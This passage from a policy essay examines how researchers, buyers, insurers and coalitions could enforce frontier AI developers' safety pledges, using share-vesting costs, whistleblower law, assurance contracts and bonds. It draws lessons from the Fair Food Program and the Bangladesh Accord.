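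For enforcing pledges, though, it matters more whether researchers would leave *because* of a breach. Someone who refuses to work for any frontier developer has nothing more to withhold from one that breaks its pledges, so the refusal gives developers no reason to keep them. Halberstadt more usefully suggests that researchers take the job, state publicly beforehand what would make them leave, and try to resign together if it happens.

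### Shares, replacements and silence

Researchers who resign bear the financial cost themselves. At the price of Anthropic's November share sale, 0.001% of the company is worth $15 million. A researcher promised $12 million in shares that vest evenly over four years would lose $9 million by resigning after the first year. The developer normally gets the unvested shares back and can use them to hire a replacement.

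Wealth can also make it easier to leave. A researcher who has vested shares and can sell them no longer needs the job. *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) reported in July that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees were about to become extremely rich and were already exploring philanthropy. Staff usually can't sell their shares for some months after a company goes public, so the Anthropic employees whose wealth would make it easiest to resign may not be able to use it until 2027. By then, they may also own so many shares that they don't want a scandal that could lower their value.

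*Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes former colleagues who feel that if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. They are probably right that a developer could replace one researcher who left alone. But if forty people on a team of fifty left on the same day, the developer would struggle to find forty equally experienced people, and the ten who remained would have to train them.

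Staff organising a departure like that have to discuss what the company did wrong, and confidentiality terms make this risky. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares that had already vested. It dropped the terms after Vox reported them. The Chinese news site Huxiu lists similar terms among the pressures on people who leave leading developers.

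### When AI does the research

Staff may have less leverage as AI takes over more of their work. Willison reports that Anthropic already produces 80% of its code with its own tool, Claude Code. OpenAI wants AI systems to do a significant fraction of its research by 2028, according to SmarterX.

METR examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can only partly check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

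How much AI weakens researchers' leverage over a developer depends on whether it helps them or replaces them. Suppose developers A and B each have 100 researchers who each do one unit of research, and 30 resign from A. Without AI, A does 70% as much research as B. If AI doubles what every researcher can do, A produces 140 units to B's 200, which is still 70%. If AI instead adds 400 units at each company without human help, A produces 470 units to B's 500, or 94%, so the resignations hardly matter.

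METR's finding doesn't show which case is more accurate. Huxiu's account suggests that in September researchers still had to give the AI ideas and directions, so the first case probably fits better for now. The few people who direct large numbers of AI agents may have more leverage than before. But if developers succeed in automating the rest of the research, researchers will lose most of their power to punish a broken pledge by leaving, though their knowledge of what happened inside the company will still matter.

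### Telling the other groups

Customers, insurers and regulators struggle to find out whether a developer kept its pledges, and staff can tell them. In April 2025 more than 30 people, including nine former OpenAI employees, publicly urged California's attorney general to act on the company's plan to become a for-profit business (Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). He later approved a revised plan with binding conditions on safety reviews. He was already looking into the matter before the letter, so the former staff were not solely responsible for the outcome.

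Under California's SB 53, a developer may not punish an employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law itself. This protection covers only employees responsible for managing the most serious risks. The law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so a covered employee should be protected when reporting to the state that a large developer skipped a test it had promised in its framework. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

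SB 53 doesn't extend this protection to employees who take the same information to a watchdog or a journalist. OpenAI parted ways with three researchers around the start of October because, it said, they had "mishandled sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared it with an outside AI safety organisation. The public doesn't know what they shared. OpenAI may have had good reason to act, since a careless leak could expose model weights or security flaws, but other employees will have noticed that three colleagues lost their jobs.

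Securities law can even make reporting a developer profitable. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. If a developer falsely told investors that it had run a test, an employee whose report led to a $100 million penalty could receive at least $10 million, more than the researcher in the earlier example gave up by resigning. These rewards would apply only to false statements that matter to investors, and many broken safety pledges would not involve such statements.

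Whistleblowers also have to be specific. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from warning the public. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that they called the company reckless but gave few details. A general warning may move the public, as Coxon's did, but an insurer or regulator needs to know which test the developer skipped and when.

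Some staff help the other groups by going to work for them. Joe Benton left Anthropic for METR to show that independent checks on developers are possible. Other former employees have founded AVERI, which promotes outside audits. They bring the expertise an auditor would need to recognise a breach.

### Pledging not to apply

No organisation appears to have collected promises from researchers to refuse work at any frontier developer that breaks a safety pledge. Halberstadt's title mentions a boycott, but he is arguing with individuals who turn down safety jobs, and he does not say how many there are.

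Technology workers have made similar promises over other issues. In December 2016, 2,843 of them pledged not to help the US government build databases for targeting people by religion or origin, and to resign if their employers forced them to take part. The government never set up the registry of Muslims that had prompted the pledge, so the promise was never tested.

In 2019 more than 1,200 students at 17 American colleges promised not to work for the data company Palantir until it stopped supplying the immigration agency ICE. This was closer to what a pledge about AI safety would need, since the students named a company and set a condition for ending their boycott. Palantir kept supplying ICE. It could hire from many other colleges, and most of the students had probably never planned to apply.

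## What would bind a coalition to act when a pledge is broken?

The students who promised not to work for Palantir could have changed their minds without penalty. Business customers, suppliers and rival developers are in much the same position. Even if they all agree that a developer broke its word, each of them can usually do better by continuing to deal with it. A coalition therefore needs to either penalize members that keep dealing with the developer or take that decision away from its members.

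### Ten buyers and one developer

Suppose ten companies buy from one developer, each bringing it $50 million of profit, and breaking a safety pledge is worth $300 million to the developer. Losing six buyers would only cancel out that gain, so at least seven have to leave to deter the breach. Each buyer that leaves has to spend $10 million on moving to another model.

Suppose all ten promise to leave. If they did, the developer would lose $500 million, more than enough to make breaking the pledge unprofitable. But it can offer five of them a discount of $5 million each to stay. Each of the five is then $15 million better off than if it had left, because it also saves the $10 million cost of moving. The developer loses $250 million from the other five and $25 million in discounts, and is still $25 million better off than if it had kept the pledge.

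If the developer expected to make $300 million from the breach, it could pay each of the ten buyers up to $30 million to stay before the breach stopped being worthwhile. A buyer that accepted $30 million would gain $40 million in total, because it would also save the $10 million that leaving would cost. The coalition can remove that gain by fining any member that accepts $40 million. The developer would then have to spend at least the full $300 million to keep all ten buyers.

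If this threat works, no buyer moves or pays the penalty. But it works only on a developer that thinks ahead. Once a developer has broken the pledge, each returning buyer is worth another $50 million to it, so it might pay a buyer nearly that much to come back. The penalty would then have to be $60 million to hold the coalition together.

### Threshold pledges

The buyers first have to join the coalition, and none of them wants to be the only one to leave the developer. A threshold pledge, which economists call an assurance contract, removes that risk because it binds nobody until enough others have signed. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) explains the idea with a town that needs a six-foot dike to hold back a flood. Nobody wants to work on a dike that will end up too low, so the mayor announces that work will start only if enough people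 turn up to finish it.

The ten buyers could promise to leave the developer after a breach, on condition that at least seven of them sign. Each buyer would still prefer that seven others sign, because it would then benefit from the threat without taking on any obligation. If the pledge required all ten signatures, no buyer could rely on the others in this way, but the developer could block the pledge by offering a single buyer up to $300 million to refuse. With a threshold of seven, it would have to keep four buyers out and could offer each of them up to $75 million. That is two and a half times the $30 million it could offer each buyer once the coalition existed, and a penalty for breaking the promise doesn't affect a company that never signed.

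A threshold pledge can also fail because buyers expect it to. If signing takes even a little effort, a buyer that expects too few signatures won't bother, which makes failure more likely. Tabarrok proposes paying the signers if the threshold isn't met. A foundation could offer $100,000 to every buyer that signs a pledge that fails, which would give buyers that expect failure a reason to sign. The foundation would owe at most $600,000, because a seventh signature would make the pledge succeed.

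This works only if enough buyers value the safety pledge at more than their promise might cost them. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that such schemes usually can't raise much money, because organisers struggle to identify enough people who value the result that highly. The hospital in the earlier example would not be one of these buyers, because moving would cost it far more than its share of the benefit.

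Staff who want to criticise their employer worry instead that it will punish whoever speaks first. In *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts*, Cashman (2026) proposes collecting signatures in private and publishing them only when there are enough to protect everyone who signed. If too few people sign, the organiser destroys the list.

Suppose one employee has signed a public letter. Four colleagues agree with it, but each will sign only if the letter would then have enough names, including their own. One needs at least two names, another needs three, and the other two need five. The first two sign in turn, which brings the total to three. The letter then stalls, because either of the remaining two would bring it only to four by signing alone. If an organiser privately collects both signatures and publishes them together, the letter reaches five names and nobody has been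 exposed in a smaller group than they would accept.

The staff in this example may know that their colleagues agree with them. Cashman (2026), in *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, distinguishes their problem from one in which people misjudge what others privately think. A poll would therefore not be enough to get them to sign.

About half of the Google and OpenAI staff who signed the letter supporting Anthropic in February did so anonymously. Under Cashman's scheme, they could have agreed to be named only if enough others did too. But whoever holds the list might leak it, and the published letter would commit the signers only to an opinion. Even if it said that they would resign, a court probably wouldn't force them to. Companies that signed a threshold pledge of this kind would also risk breaking competition law.

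### Contract clauses and bonds

A company can write the sanction into its own purchase contract without an agreement with other buyers. The contract would end automatically if a named auditor found that the developer had broken a particular version of its safety framework. The buyer's managers wouldn't have to decide whether to end the contract while the developer was offering them a discount.

However, if the buyer and the developer both want to continue after a breach, they can agree to change their contract. To prevent this, the buyer has to make its promise to somebody else, such as a union or a charity, that can take it to court or arbitration if it breaks that promise. American courts often refuse to enforce an agreed payment for a breach that is far larger than the likely harm, so a charity that had lost nothing might not be able to collect $40 million.

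A bond would penalize a breach without requiring buyers to leave. The developer deposits $350 million with a neutral holder and forfeits it if a named body finds a breach. Since breaking the pledge is worth $300 million, the developer would lose $50 million by doing it, and it couldn't avoid that loss by offering customers discounts. If it could otherwise earn 5% on the deposit, the bond costs it $17.5 million a year. Buyers would have to ask for the bond before signing their contracts, while the developer still wanted their business. The forfeited money should go to somebody other than the buyers, so that the buyers have no reason to invent breaches.

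A real bond would probably have to be much larger. Anthropic took in about $6.7 billion a month at October's pace. If releasing a model before its safeguards were ready raised that revenue by a tenth for three months, the company would take in an extra $2 billion. It has enough cash to post a bond of that size, but its customers would need a lot of bargaining power to make it do so.

Clauses and bonds both depend on a neutral body to declare the breach. That body will sometimes be wrong, which is one reason to start with a small sanction and increase it only if the developer doesn't repair the breach. The sanction should end when somebody has confirmed the repair, whereas Genoa lifted its embargo on Tabriz when it had only a promise.

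Small first steps are better suited to a late safety report than to a skipped test. If a developer has released a model without testing whether it could help someone make biological weapons, a two-month warning lets the developer keep selling the model for two months while the public remains exposed. In that case the coalition would have to stop the sales immediately.

### The Fair Food Program

Under the Fair Food Program, some large American food companies have given up the right to buy from suppliers that break a code of conduct. The programme began in 2010 on Florida tomato farms, where federal prosecutors had won convictions against more than a dozen employers and supervisors for abusing their workers. The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' organisation, had spent years persuading restaurant chains and supermarkets to sign agreements, partly by threatening boycotts.

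Fourteen large buyers now take part in the Fair Food Program, according to the Fair Food Standards Council's *2024 State of the Program Report* (2025). They pay growers a little extra for produce, and the growers pass that money on to the workers. Buyers must also stop buying from any grower that the programme suspends. They make this promise to the workers' organisation, so a buyer and a suspended grower can't cancel it between themselves.

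The council's staff inspect the farms, examine payroll records, interview at least half of the workers present and answer a complaints line day and night. A grower found to have used forced or child labour faces immediate suspension. For most other violations, the grower gets a plan for fixing the problem, then probation if it doesn't follow the plan, and suspension if it still does nothing. A suspended grower can sell to the buyers again only after the inspectors confirm that it has fixed the problem.

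Nearly all the suspensions came in the first three seasons. The programme has never suspended a grower twice and has suspended nobody since 2019. Growers' average compliance score rises from 54 out of 100 at the start to 95 after about ten years of membership. The threat of losing the buyers now seems to be enough to keep growers compliant.

These figures come from the programme itself, and the low number of suspensions could also reflect lenient inspections. In the 2021–22 season, only 59% of growers met the rules on treating injuries or quickly fixed minor lapses, down from 94% a year earlier. The council partly blames new members that had no systems in place, but it put no growers on probation. Still, ProPublica reports that outside researchers and labour experts also credit the programme with large improvements.

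The Florida Tomato Growers Exchange tried to keep its members united against the programme by threatening to fine any of them $100,000 for cooperating with the workers' coalition. One grower left the exchange because it wanted to sell to McDonald's and Taco Bell, and the exchange then dropped the threat. The ten buyers' penalty would fail in the same way if a member could escape it by resigning.

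The programme covers only about 50 of the country's nearly 2 million farms. Wendy's and Kroger have resisted years of pressure to join, and most buyers that joined the programme apply it to only a few crops. Experts told ProPublica that more farms would sign up if more buyers insisted on it.

### The Bangladesh Accord

In the Fair Food Program, buyers punish growers. The Bangladesh Accord also lets unions take action against a buyer that doesn't do its part. In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed at least 1,138 people, most of them garment workers. Forty clothing brands and retailers soon signed the Accord, a binding safety agreement with two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions. By July 2015, the number of brands and retailers had grown to 220, according to the International Accord, the body that now runs the agreement.

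Independent engineers inspected the factories. If an owner refused to repair a hazard, the brands first notified the factory, then warned it, and finally all stopped buying from it. According to the RMG Sustainability Council's *Key information to help you navigate the factories page*, until May 2019 the brands also had to drop every other factory in the same company group. An owner therefore couldn't move the orders to another of its factories. Just Style reported that the programme had cut off 133 factories by about 2019.

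In 2016 the unions brought two brands to arbitration in The Hague. They accused one brand of failing to make its factories fix hazards on time and failing to ensure that the factories could afford the repairs. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) records that the arbitrators accepted the cases but kept the brands' names secret. Both brands settled at least about two months before the main hearing was due. One agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund for workers, according to The Financial Express' *Global apparel brand agrees to fix Bdesh factory flaws*. IndustriALL (2018), one of the two union federations, confirmed in July of that year that the brands had met all the terms.

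The cases showed that a union could enforce a brand's promise. But each took more than a year to settle, and a developer that had released a model without a promised test could sell it throughout a delay that long. The $2 million comes to at most about $13,000 per factory, and because the brands' names were kept secret, neither was publicly disgraced.

The Accord weakened after factory owners gained a share of control. Under pressure from owners and the government, the brands and unions agreed in 2019 to hand the Accord's work in Bangladesh to a new body, the RMG Sustainability Council. Unions held half the votes in the Accord but have only a third in the council, where owners also sit on the board.

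*Backsliding Toward Disaster?* (2025), by the labour-rights groups CCC, WRC and MSN, examined the results. The council had added a grace period for factories that seemed cooperative or had fixed 90% of their original faults, even if the remaining faults included a missing fire alarm. It cut off 24 factories in 2021 but only five in the first ten months of 2024. The criticised organisations replied that they were helping more factories finish their repairs, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh labour groups warn factory safety risks backsliding into disaster*.

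That could explain some of the fall, as it might in the Fair Food Program. But the council recorded in its own 2023 minutes that "it is much easier for the factories to get de-escalated now". The groups also found firmer evidence in customs records. At least 13 of the 57 factories the council had cut off were still shipping clothes to Accord brands more than 60 days later, though the council had not readmitted any of them.

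The owners' associations had promised to withdraw these factories' customs permits within four weeks. In return, the Accord no longer immediately punished an owner's other factories. The brands had therefore replaced a sanction they controlled with one that depended on the suppliers' associations. In cases where the groups had complete data, withdrawing the permit took more than 13 months on average.

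The Accord has still kept growing. In September, the International Accord (2026) counted 300 brands, which buy about $26 billion of goods a year from more than 2,000 factories in Bangladesh and Pakistan. But brands can refuse to join, and IndustriALL reported that four, including Hugo Boss and LPP, said they would not sign this year's renewed agreement for Pakistan. Hundreds of factories in Bangladesh have still not finished their repairs, according to an April update published with the International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* (2026). The current agreement for Bangladesh expires on 31 December, and in April the brands and unions were still preparing to negotiate a new one.

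### A few sellers and many buyers

Both programmes get their leverage from large buyers that can choose among many suppliers. A supermarket that drops one tomato farm can buy from another, while the farm may lose much of its income. AI has few sellers and many buyers. About 900 of Anthropic's large customers, each spending the average for that group, would have to leave for a year to cancel out the $2 billion from the early release. They would then compete for the few other models good enough to replace Anthropic's.

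A programme like the Accord would be easier to set up with buyers that spend far more than average, such as governments or Anthropic's five largest customers. Each could sign a separate agreement with an outside body, as the food companies did with the farmworkers. But the developer would have to believe that the outside body could make these buyers leave, despite the cost of switching developers.

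It is also less obvious who should have the right to enforce the agreement. Garment workers could die if a brand ignored its promise, so their unions had a strong reason to sue. A developer's staff may know that it skipped a test, but most of the people at risk are members of the public, who have no union to represent them. A non-profit could act for them if it had the money for a long case and the right to see confidential test results.

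### Linking the groups together

Few customers can punish a developer alone, but one group's requirement could trigger another's. A hospital could require any developer it buys from to hold a large insurance policy, and the insurer could require an independent audit to check that the developer had run its promised tests. A law could require both the insurance and the audit, so neither the hospital nor the insurer could drop its condition to win business.

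If the developer then skips a test, the auditor reports it, the insurer suspends the policy, and the developer can no longer legally sell the model. The insurer restores the policy once the developer has run the test and the auditor has confirmed the result. The hospital never has to interpret a safety framework or persuade other hospitals to leave the developer too. American nuclear operators already work under a similar arrangement.

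The audit is probably the weakest step, since no auditor can yet rule out serious deception by a developer, and an auditor that wants to keep its client may not look very hard. The Fair Food Standards Council, which has an interest in criticising rival inspection schemes, gives two examples of industry-sponsored audits that missed serious problems. In Florida, auditors sponsored by the food industry announced that they had found no slave labour on the farms they visited. On the same day, by the council's account, workers escaped from a truck where their boss had locked them up, and some of them had worked on those farms. A garment factory in Rana Plaza passed an industry-sponsored audit shortly before the building collapsed.

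The chain would also fail if insurers stood to lose too little to care about a bad audit. If no insurer would cover any developer, the government would probably grant exemptions rather than stop them all. It might also exempt a developer whose models its armed forces relied on, and a developer that expected an exemption would have less reason to keep its pledges.

A sanction that depends on several steps can often fail even when each step is fairly reliable. Suppose the auditor detects 80% of breaches, the insurer acts on 70% of the auditor's findings, and the government enforces 70% of the resulting suspensions. The developer is then punished for only about 39% of its breaches. To deter a breach worth $300 million to the developer, the punishment would have to cost the developer more than $765 million.

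A bond that the developer forfeits automatically when the auditor finds a breach would avoid the last two steps. It would have to exceed $375 million because the auditor still misses one breach in five, so the $350 million bond in the earlier example would be slightly too small. If the auditor caught only one breach in five, the developer would have to deposit more than $1.5 billion.
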